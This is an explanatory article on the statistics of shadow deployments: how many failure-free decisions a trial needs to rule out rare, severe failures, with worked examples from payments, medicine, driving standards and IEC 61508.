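# How long a shadow deployment must run to show that rare, severe failures are unlikely

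## What a shadow run is and what its length can show

A shadow run is a trial in which a new automated system processes real cases, but its decisions go only into a log and have no effect. The incumbent, meaning the person, process or older system that already does the work, still decides the same cases, and its decisions take effect. Engineers also call this shadow mode, shadow deployment or a parallel run, and here the terms mean the same thing.

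Organisations use shadow runs before they hand over decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. If a run ends without a serious mistake, how much reassurance that gives depends on how many decisions the system made during the run and how rare such a mistake would be. A system that makes one disastrous decision in every hundred thousand will nearly always make none in its first thousand.

Suppose a company's finance staff approve payments to suppliers. The company has software that could approve them instead, but it worries that the software might send a large sum to a fraudster, with no way to get the money back. The staff are the incumbent. A failure is a decision that would have caused this severe harm if the company had carried it out. Lesser mistakes, such as holding up a genuine invoice for a day, matter to the finance department but don't count as failures here.

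### How a shadow run works

For each payment request, the run goes through the same steps:

1. The request arrives, and the company's software sends one copy to a member of staff and another to the new system.
2. The new system decides whether to approve. The log stores that decision, along with the time and the information the system had.
3. The member of staff decides, and the bank acts on that decision alone.
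4. Someone, or a script, compares the two decisions and picks out the cases that need a closer look.
5. Reviewers adjudicate: they decide from the record whether the new system's decision would have been a failure.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives code for a log of this kind. Each entry holds the time, the action each controller chose, the cost a separate safety model predicts for each action, and the difference between the two predictions.

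A disagreement between the old and new systems does not necessarily mean that the new one failed. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a shadow run of software that chooses which outside provider should handle each request. The old rules kept routing live traffic while the new engine recorded the provider it would have picked, and operators reviewed its picks before they switched it on. In one sample record, from a stable period, the two agreed. In two others, from incidents, the old rules kept sending traffic to a degraded provider while the new engine chose a different one. Those disagreements counted in the new engine's favour. A shadow run therefore needs adjudication as well as comparison, and adjudicators also make errors.

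Sometimes the evidence needed to judge a model's output arrives late. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a shadow run of a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people at risk within the next twelve months, while rental assistance continued under the existing process. The researchers had to wait until the end of August 2023 to learn that 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services.

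### Between offline tests and live release

Bista puts the shadow run fourth of six stages. Tests on held-out scenarios come first, then stress tests in a simulator, then replay in a digital twin (a detailed software model of the real installation). The shadow run is the first stage to use live cases, but a bad decision by the new system still does no harm. After it come a canary release, which gives the new system real authority over a small share of the work, and then full deployment.

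Live cases can expose faults that prepared tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to the control software of a simulated robot arm, including some they had deliberately made faulty. Of the faults they detected, 60% were caught by tests in an isolated sandbox, and the other 40% appeared only when the upgrade ran in shadow, receiving the same inputs as the active version. The sandbox tests caught no cases of unstable retrying, which emerged under the timing of the running system. The robot and its "live" inputs were both simulated, so the 40% is no guide to what a finance department should expect. Prepared tests in other settings can also miss faults, though, because they contain only the cases somebody thought to include.

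A shadow run's decisions have no consequences. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of engineers who run machine learning systems, notes that a shadow stage cannot evaluate a product that depends on users' reactions, such as a recommender system, because users never see the shadow recommendations. Payment approval is an easier case because the shadow system's decision doesn't change the invoice it is judging.

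Shadow runs are most attractive where actions are hard to undo. Restoring last month's software may take only minutes, but it does not bring back money already sent. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) says a canary release on part of the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that can alter records or set off outside processes, Lonkar thinks a shadow run, or human approval of each action, may be more appropriate than live execution. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer services, recommends that agents first investigate live alerts while humans keep the power to change anything, and that an agent go back into shadow if its unsupported actions later increase. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized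 companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its plan for a first AI agent, but it lists autonomous payment, the present example, among the uses to avoid.

### Finding common defects and showing that failures are rare

People run shadow trials to find defects so that engineers can fix them, and to show that severe failures are rare enough to accept. These two purposes require very different amounts of evidence.

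Software engineers drew this distinction long before current systems existed. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, contrasted debug testing, in which testers look for faults in a program, with operational testing, in which they run it on the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and watch for failures. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of the reliability achieved. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, made the same claim for what they called statistical testing. A shadow run is almost automatically operational testing, because its cases come from actual use.

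Operational testing also finds defects, and it tends to find the frequent ones first. Both works describe this as an advantage, because fixing the most frequent failures improves reliability the most. But Frankl and colleagues measured a bug's importance only by how much it adds to the failure rate, and noted that they had left consequences aside. When consequences are considered, the same tendency is a weakness, because the defect that empties the company's account may be the last to appear.

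A shadow run finds frequent defects quickly. According to *The Integrator Advantage*, running an agent beside the existing process reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations, and corrections that employees had been making without anyone noticing. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) documents a shadow run of a component meant to flag fabricated content in an AI system's output. On its first production run, the component wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, an error that would have recurred every day. Wu fixed it the same day, and the component flagged nothing over the next 26 days.

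Those 26 days are much harder to interpret than the first one. They show that the daily false alarm had gone, but not that the component would catch a fabrication, because there may have been none to catch. Wu had set the criteria for ending the shadow run before reading its data, and under them a clean window was enough to switch the component on, even though its usefulness was still unproven. Wu had also committed in advance to reporting any lack of alarms in the live period as absence of evidence. The component flagged nothing in 12 observed days of live operation either, so Wu reported its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) as undefined.

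Suppose the payment system mishandles one request in 50 because it misreads a particular invoice format. The chance of seeing no example in 500 requests is about 4 in 100,000, so the company will almost certainly find out. Suppose the same system would also approve a ruinous fraud once in 100,000 requests. The chance of seeing no example in the same 500 requests is 99.5%, so the company would almost certainly see a clean record on fraud whether or not the flaw existed. The length a shadow run needs therefore depends on showing that severe failures are rare, since a run long enough for that will also expose the common defects.

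### Exposure, failure rate and the chance of seeing nothing

Exposure is the amount of operation that a trial observes. The natural unit is a decision for the payment system, and might be a mile for a vehicle or an hour for a machine that runs continuously. Calendar time is a poor measure of exposure. The homelessness trial, for example, lasted a year but observed only 100 predictions.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. A simple program treats the same input the same way every time, and Frankl and colleagues model such a program as having a fixed set of inputs on which it fails. Its failures can still be described by a rate because nobody knows which request will arrive next, or whether it belongs to that set. The failure rate therefore depends on both the system and its operational profile, which is the mix of cases and conditions it meets and how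 often each occurs. The same payment software could have a much higher failure rate at a company that fraudsters target daily than at one they rarely target.

The simplest model makes two assumptions. Every decision has the same chance $p$ of being a failure, and the outcome of one decision has no bearing on the next. Real payments strain both, since one fraudster may send a dozen similar invoices in an afternoon, but the model is the place to start. Under it, the number of failures in $n$ decisions follows the binomial distribution:

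$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that $k$ particular decisions all fail, $(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance that all the others succeed, and the bracketed term counts the ways to choose which $k$ decisions fail. For a clean record, $k = 0$ and the formula becomes $(1-p)^n$.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100 and the trial covers 100 decisions. Such a trial contains one failure on average, but the probability that it contains none is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A trial without failures therefore doesn't prove that the true rate is below 1 in 100.

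When failures are rare and decisions numerous, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answers. Write $m = np$ for the expected number of failures in the whole trial. The Poisson distribution then gives

$$P(k \text{ failures}) \approx \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}$$

and the chance of a clean record is about $e^{-m}$. With one expected failure, that is $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%. The two models agree closely on the other outcomes too:

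| Failures seen in 100 decisions, at a rate of 1 in 100 | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 8.0% |

The Poisson form needs only a failure rate and an amount of exposure, so it also works for hours and miles, which have no natural count of separate tries. The chance of seeing no failures depends only on the product of the rate and the exposure. If a system fails on average once in a million decisions and makes a million decisions, that product is 1 and the chance is 37%. If the failure is a hundred times rarer, the trial needs a hundred times the exposure to provide the same evidence.

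### Confidence level and power

A shadow run of this kind ends in a decision to accept or reject the system. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* describes reliability demonstration tests, the equivalent trials for military equipment, as primarily a way to accept or reject an item, with an estimate of its true reliability as a by-product. To decide, the company needs a rule for passing and a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate at which it would accept the system. It can still err by passing a system that is too dangerous or by rejecting one that is good enough.

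The confidence level measures protection against passing a bad system. It equals one minus the largest chance that a system at or above the tolerable failure rate passes the trial. Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 in 100, which is simple to work with but far higher than any company would accept for ruinous payments, and a system passes if it has no failures in 100 decisions. A system exactly at the tolerable rate passes 37% of the time. Worse systems pass less often; one that fails once in 50 decisions, for example, passes 13% of the time. The largest chance is therefore 37%, and the confidence level is 63%.

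Power is the chance that a system which is good enough passes, and it depends on how good the system is. Under the same rule, a system that fails once in 1,000 decisions passes 90% of the time. One that fails once in 200 passes only 61% of the time, even though it fails half as often as the company allows.

Doubling the trial to 200 decisions, still with no failures allowed, raises the confidence level to 87%. It also lowers the power for the 1-in-200 system to 37%, because each extra decision gives an acceptable system another chance to fail. A company that considers only the confidence level can therefore design a trial that its own acceptable software will probably fail.

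Lonkar's simulation shows that a cautious gate can reject many good updates, although this gate compared average scores instead of counting rare failures. The gate screened updates that AI agents propose for themselves. With 5,000 evaluation samples per update and an unbiased evaluator, it accepted no harmful update in any of 3,000 simulated campaigns, but it accepted only 52.6% of the beneficial ones. With 20,000 samples, it accepted all the beneficial updates and still no harmful ones. More data helped because it made the estimate of the average more precise, but more data alone does not restore power under a rule that forbids any failure.

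Neither quantity is the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely the system was to be unsafe before the trial. A confidence level of 63% means that a system with the tolerable failure rate would fail the trial 63% of the time, not that a system which has passed is 63% likely to be safe. Lonkar knew the prior probability, having set the simulation so that half of all updates were harmful, but a finance department has no such figure for its payment software.

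## Choosing the failure, the unit of exposure and the rate to rule out

Confidence level and power both refer to a tolerable rate, which has no meaning until the company has said which mistakes count and how it will measure exposure. It has to decide both before the run starts, because after seeing the full log it could easily choose definitions that make the record look clean, even without meaning to.

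Suppose the payment company writes down these terms:

- The system makes 2,000 decisions a day.
- A failure is a decision that would wrongly release a large payment that the company could not get back.
- Exposure is the number of decisions.
- The tolerable rate is 1 failure in 1,000,000 decisions. At this volume that is about one every 500 days.

### Severity classes

A company should define a failure by the harm it would cause, however absurd or ordinary the decision looks in the log. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). Two employees missed the error. A third caught it 90 minutes after the payment posted, the bank reversed it some hours later, and no money left the bank. In 2020 Citigroup had mistakenly sent $900 million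 to creditors in a dispute over Revlon's debt. That sum was 90,000 times smaller, but the money did leave the bank, and the mistake led to the chief executive's removal and large fines.

Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped the $81 trillion from leaving. In a shadow run no money moves, so somebody has to judge whether a later safeguard would have caught each bad decision. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), European railway engineers class a technical failure by its most credible unsafe consequence. If the failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, they don't have to reduce the risk further once they have shown that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours. "Directly" means without any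 additional failure. If another safeguard could prevent the accident, engineers may use a looser limit, provided they can show that the safeguard keeps the level of safety the same.

If the company's bank independently blocked nine in ten bad payments, the approval system could fail ten times as often for the same losses. But the company would need evidence that the bank blocks that many, and a fraud convincing enough to get past the approval system may also get past the bank.

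Each severity class needs its own tolerable rate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. The method requires the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers at each of three levels: any injury, severe or worse, and fatal. In the paper's illustrative figures, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. A system that caused 700 slight injuries and 100 deaths would meet a single limit of 900 casualties, despite causing ten times as many deaths as human drivers. The method also excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The payment company needs a similar rule for frauds that nobody could have spotted from the information in the request.

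Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply separate rates to AI agents that run commands on a computer. They sort the agents' actions into 33 classes and propose how high a failure rate an operator might tolerate in each before letting an agent act without human approval:

| Actions | Number of classes | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation and tests, reading files, managing issue lists | 8 | 10% |
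| Ordinary shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction | 5 | 5% |
| Business logic, software dependencies, merging code, typed input | 7 | 2% |
| None; an illustration of a stricter choice | 0 | 0.5% |
| Remote code execution, credentials, deployment, destructive commands and other severe actions | 13 | 0%; a person must always approve |

These bands are a proposal, and Taneja and Weber's software still applies one threshold to all 20 classes that can become automatic. They let the operator set the rates, arguing that a two-person start-up and a regulated bank need not tolerate the same risk. They would never make the 13 most severe classes automatic, however much evidence there was, because a clean record does not make an action recoverable. Applied to payments, that rule would keep a person in charge of every large, irreversible transfer. But people also send wrong payments, as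 Citigroup's staff did, so the rule protects the company only if its staff are safer than the software.

The payment company might tolerate a delayed invoice once in 100 decisions and a wrong but recoverable payment once in 10,000, but an irrecoverable one only once in 1,000,000.

### The unit of exposure

Exposure should count the occasions on which harm can arise. Werling and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In what they call discrete mode, a brief event demands a response, as when another car cuts in, and the system either handles it or does not. In continuous mode the system is at work the whole time, for instance while it follows a truck, and can fail at any moment. For a brief event, they calculate the rate of injuries as

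$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \, p_b \, p_c \, p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the event occurs, $p_b$ is the chance that the system mishandles it, $p_c$ is the chance that a collision follows and $p_i$ is the chance that the collision injures someone. In continuous mode, they replace the first two terms with the share of driving time spent in the situation and the system's failure rate per hour in it.

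Payment approval fits the discrete pattern, because it can go wrong only when a request is waiting. For some systems, though, a single decision is too small a unit. If a fraudster takes twenty messages to manipulate a customer-service program, no single message is the failure, so the company should count whole sessions.

The choice can make the same evidence look very different. Suppose the payment system runs 50 internal checks on each request. Suppose also that one request in 10,000 is a serious attempt at fraud, and that failures can happen only on those. The 500 days in which the company would tolerate one failure then look like this:

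| Unit | Exposure in 500 days | Tolerable rate in that unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempt | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Hour | 12,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Decision | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Internal check | 50,000,000 | 1 in 50,000,000 |

A clean record is equally good evidence in every row, provided the company converts the tolerable rate to the same unit as the exposure. If it counted checks but kept the limit at 1 in 1,000,000, it would reach a million in ten days and appear to have 500 days' worth of evidence. The first row also shows that a million decisions may include few relevant tests, since only a hundred of them tested the system on what the company fears.

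The units stop being interchangeable when conditions change. If fraudsters make ten times as many attempts, the failure rate per decision rises tenfold while the rate per attempt stays the same. That is a reason to count attempts, but the company can count only the attempts it recognises, and an undetected fraud looks like an ordinary invoice in the log. Decisions are a reasonable compromise because the company can count them exactly.

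Similar conversions arise in transport. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that engineers normally calculate the average probability of a failure per flight hour by dividing its probability during a typical flight by the flight's mean length in hours. A landing fault that occurs once in a million flights therefore has a rate of one in a million hours on one-hour flights and one in 10 million hours on ten-hour flights, though each landing is just as risky. For cars, converting hours to distance depends on speed. One death in 10 million hours is one in 300 million kilometres at 30 km/h and one in a billion kilometres at 100 km/h.

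Even with the right unit, two trials with the same total exposure can test the system under different conditions. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that a million copies of a program running for an hour each give no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. Likewise, 500 copies of the payment system could make a million decisions in one day without running through a month-end. IEC 61508, the industrial standard that defines safety integrity levels, has separate limits for failures per demand and per hour, but neither limit distinguishes many short runs from a few long ones with the same total.

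### An absolute rate or the incumbent's rate

The company's target of 1 in 1,000,000 is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on how well the staff perform. The company could instead have set a comparative target, requiring the system to be no worse than its staff. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two comparative targets from transport. A positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle to carry a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to improve on the safety and performance of the systems before it.

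The European Union uses both kinds of target in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for approving automated driving systems. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, as an indicative overall limit for bringing such systems to market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change that figure. The rules also require manufacturers to show that their vehicles do not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Without the scenario test, a better average could hide a worse record with cyclists, for example.

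With an absolute target, everyone knows from the first day how much evidence they need, and the target stays equally strict even if the current decision-makers are careless. But it may have little to do with how well the company's staff already perform. If they make two irrecoverable mistakes in a million decisions, requiring a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 could mean rejecting software that would have made a third fewer. If they make one in ten million, software that just meets the target would make ten times as many.

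Many absolute targets began as comparisons. Past accident data showed about one crash from technical causes in 10 million flying hours, according to the UK government's *Regulatory Article 1230*, a military airworthiness rule. Dividing that rate among roughly 100 dangerous failure conditions on a large airliner gives aviation's limit of one occurrence per billion flying hours for each condition.

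A comparative target directly addresses the choice the company faces, but the company has to specify which incumbent it means. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, call for performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. The January draft said "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, since accident statistics include drunk and reckless drivers. The comparison also has to cover the same work. Werling and colleagues note that restricting a system to easier conditions can make its target stricter, because people also crash less in those conditions. If the company's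 staff keep the difficult invoices, it should compare the software with their record on the easy ones.

The larger difficulty is that the company may not know its staff's rate. Citigroup had 10 near misses of a billion dollars or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal document described by The Irish Times. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public data on how often they occur across the industry. Irrecoverable losses are rarer than near misses, and a single company may have seen one or none.

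Suppose the payment company's staff have released one such payment in five years, during which they made 3.65 million decisions. Their estimated failure rate is 1 in 3.65 million, but with only one event the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 144 million to about 1 in 655,000. Their true rate could be far below the company's tolerable rate or somewhat above it. Watching them during the shadow run would add little, because even staff who fail at the tolerable rate would make only one such mistake in 500 days on average. An absolute target is therefore more workable for this company, with the staff's record as a rough check on whether the target is sensible.

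### Working back from planned use

A tolerable rate says little until the company multiplies it by the volume of work it plans to hand over. At a failure rate of $p$, it should expect $Np$ failures in $N$ decisions, and the chance of at least one is one minus the chance of a clean record:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Taneja and Weber use these formulas to warn operators about the 0.5% limit they use as an example. Over 1,000 unattended actions, a failure rate of 0.5% gives 5 expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. They advise anyone with a quarterly failure budget to derive the rate from that budget.

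At the payment company's tolerable rate, the same arithmetic gives:

| Period of live use | Decisions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60,000 | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 1 year | 730,000 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 500 days | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5 years | 3,650,000 | 3.65 | 97% |

A company that accepts one failure in a million decisions should expect to lose a large payment about once every 500 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the loss would harm the company. If each failure costs 250,000 dollars on average, the expected loss is 25 cents per decision, which the company can compare with what it saves in staff time.

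That reasoning breaks down if a single loss would bankrupt the company. It then has to limit the chance of any failure at all. For a chance $q$ of at least one failure in $N$ decisions, the rate it can allow is

$$p = 1-(1-q)^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{N}$$

Keeping the chance of a failure over five years to 10% would require a rate of about 1 in 35 million, or one failure every 47 years. The payment example assumes that a loss would hurt the company but not ruin it.

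The limit of 1 in 1,000,000 covers irrecoverable payments of every kind. If the company wants separate limits for fraud, duplicate payments and mistyped amounts, they must add up to that total, much as aviation engineers divided up their crash rate. The company should also use the volume it expects after the handover. If automation lets it take on twice as many suppliers and the system makes 4,000 decisions a day, the same rate means a failure about every 250 days.

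## Calculating the length of a run with no failures

A dangerous system can get through a run without failing by luck, but the company can calculate how likely that is for any given failure rate. The usual practice is to rule out any rate that would produce a run with no failures at most 5% of the time, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

At a failure rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ clean decisions is $(1-p)^n$. The zero-failure bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance is exactly 5%:

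$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives the length of the run:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The top line is −2.996. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ decisions with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, the rule requires 300 clean decisions, while the exact formula requires 299. The rule always slightly overestimates the upper bound on the failure rate, and the error is larger in small samples. After 10 clean decisions, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

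Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, used the exact formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkouts. For 95% confidence that the software would miss fewer than 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% of under-age customers, the formula gave 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3 test subjects, which they rounded up to 60, 600 and 1,500, the same numbers the rule of three gives. They set the software's age threshold after seeing the results, at the lowest value that caught every minor in the test, and acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. The bound assumes that the system was finalized before the run, so the payment company can't adjust its software until the log shows no failures and then count the same decisions as evidence.

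For a confidence level $c$ other than 95%, the 3 becomes $-\ln(1-c)$. The table gives these multipliers and the number of decisions without a failure that each requires. The last column shows how long the payment system would take to make that many decisions at 2,000 a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% (× 2.30) | 95% (× 3.00) | 99% (× 4.61) | 99.9% (× 6.91) | Time needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
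| 1 in 100 | 230 | 300 | 461 | 691 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,610 | 6,910 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 | 46,100 | 69,100 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 691,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 3 million | 4.61 million | 6.91 million | 1,500 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 million | 30 million | 46.1 million | 69.1 million | 41 years |
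| 1 in 100 million | 230 million | 300 million | 461 million | 691 million | 410 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 4.61 billion | 6.91 billion | 4,100 years |

Raising the confidence level lengthens the run much less than ruling out a lower failure rate does. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the run 2.3 times as long, whereas ruling out a rate ten times lower makes it ten times as long.

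The company can tolerate one failure in 1,000,000 decisions, so it needs about 3 million decisions without a failure, which will take 1,500 days, or a little over four years. A one-month run would give it 60,000 decisions. If none of them failed, the company could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 20,000, which is about 36 irrecoverable payments a year.

The calculation also works in units of time. If failures occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance of none in $T$ days is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $T = 3/\lambda$. Since $1/\lambda$ is the mean interval between failures, a run at the same volume as live use must last three times the mean interval it is meant to rule out. Ruling out a failure every 500 days takes 1,500 days, and ruling out one every ten years takes thirty years. If the volume will double after the handover, a failure every 500 days in the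 shadow run becomes one every 250 days in live use. Ruling that out still takes 1,500 days at the old volume, which is six times the live interval. The RAND Corporation used the same arithmetic to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

A run with no failures changes only what the company can reasonably believe about the system's failure rate; it doesn't make the system safer. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain that a process with a constant failure rate is memoryless, so if the mean time to the next failure is 500 days, it is still 500 days after any number of days without a failure.

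### Clean records in medicine

Doctors use the rule because a new treatment often has a short record with no serious complications. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Later writers often credit them with inventing the rule, although Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also cite a 1981 paper by Louis.

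One of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, which Winkler and colleagues retell, concerns a dye that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new dye describes 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the standard dye's. Even if the new dye were as risky as the standard one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would have a serious reaction.

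In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the rule for surgeons and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and surgeons were reporting series with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues reminded them that a complication missing from one series can still happen in the next.

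### Twenty-six clean days

The observer program that Wu built to flag fabricated content ran in shadow once each morning from 30 June to 25 July 2026. Wu counted a day as clean if the observer raised no alarm, and all 26 days were clean. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of 11.5% on the share of days with an alarm, and the exact formula gives 10.9%. An observer that raised an alarm once every nine days on average would still have had a 5% chance of 26 clean days.

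The bound does not cover fabrications that the observer missed, because a day with one would also have counted as clean. In a separate test, Wu gave the observer's fixed detection rules four fabrications of kinds they had not been written to detect, and the rules caught none.

Wu also tested those rules on four legitimate documents and got no false alarms. Four is too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the false-alarm rate, if the documents were a fair sample. More days help, provided the system stays the same. Adding Wu's 12 live days and another 56 without an alarm by early October brings the total to 94 days and the bound to about 3%. But Wu had added a new detection rule in August, so the observer wasn't the same on all 94 days.

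The payment company could make a similar mistake by counting a day as free of failures whenever its software agreed with its staff. The rule would then give an upper limit on the rate of disagreements, and the company would not count a fraud that deceived both.

### Failure-free hours in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Annex D of the standard's seventh part lists how much failure-free operation existing software needs to qualify for each. It counts demands for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and hours for continuous ones. These are its figures for 95% confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them:

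| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

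Every figure is 3 divided by the lowest failure rate in its band. Ladkin and Littlewood divide by the highest rate in their tables, so their requirements are a tenth as large: 30,000 clean demands at level 4 instead of 300,000. The shorter run is enough to show that a system is within the band or better, but showing that it reaches the strict end takes the longer run. A single machine would take about 340 years to collect the 3 million hours for level 1, so evidence for continuous functions has to come from many copies. The payment company's limit of 1 in 1,000,000 is ten times stricter than the strictest rate in the per-demand column.

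The annex's multiplier of 3 is for a one-sided confidence bound, although Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, criticize the annex for giving two-sided intervals when a user wants to know only how high the rate might be. They are right that the difference matters, and it can confuse anyone who checks the rule of three with statistical software. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, and with no failures its upper end is about $3.7/n$, which is a one-sided 97.5% bound.

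The larger dispute is over whether to use the table at all. Daniels and Tudor argue that software rarely has a constant chance of failure. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and a failure the next day. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, because a program whose behaviour depends on the date has to be tested on a proper sample of dates. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that a run supports no conclusion about inputs it never contained. The example is also weak evidence against the rule of three, because 35,040 hours without a failure rule out only failures more frequent than one every 16 months, and this program fails once in four years.

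Daniels and Tudor's other main example is a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th use. Ladkin answers that clearing the program's memory before each use would prevent earlier cases from affecting later ones. The payment company could do that if its system assesses each request separately, but not if the system keeps a running total for each supplier or learns from past invoices.

Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should just look up a number in the annex. He and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a level 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, three times what their own table requires. The record counts only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones. The inputs an operating system receives between start-up and shutdown form one long sequence that will almost certainly never recur, and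 Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how the client could show that the distributions match. Yet according to the annex, its method is particularly appropriate for operating systems. Ladkin (2016) calls that sentence "woefully misleading" in slides also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

The method has worked for simpler systems with modest targets. Engineers had to show that the software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually showed this with high confidence. The target is practical to test because, under the rule, it requires 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 4,600 for 99%. Demands on such a system are also rare and separate, so the outcome of one is unlikely to affect the next. Even Daniels and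 Tudor accept that the assumptions might hold for a simple interlock with no memory.

Refusing to use operating records can also mean replacing a proven program with an untried one. Ladkin knows of a company whose sensors have gone decades without a software failure. Because the software is older than IEC 61508, the standard would nominally require the company to rewrite it before using it in a new safety-critical application.

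The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508-7. Genorma's catalogue entry for that edition, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D and shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026.

The payment company should treat 3 million requests as a minimum. That number is enough only if the requests are close to independent, future conditions resemble those during the run, and reviewers recognise every failure.

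### What 95% confidence does not mean

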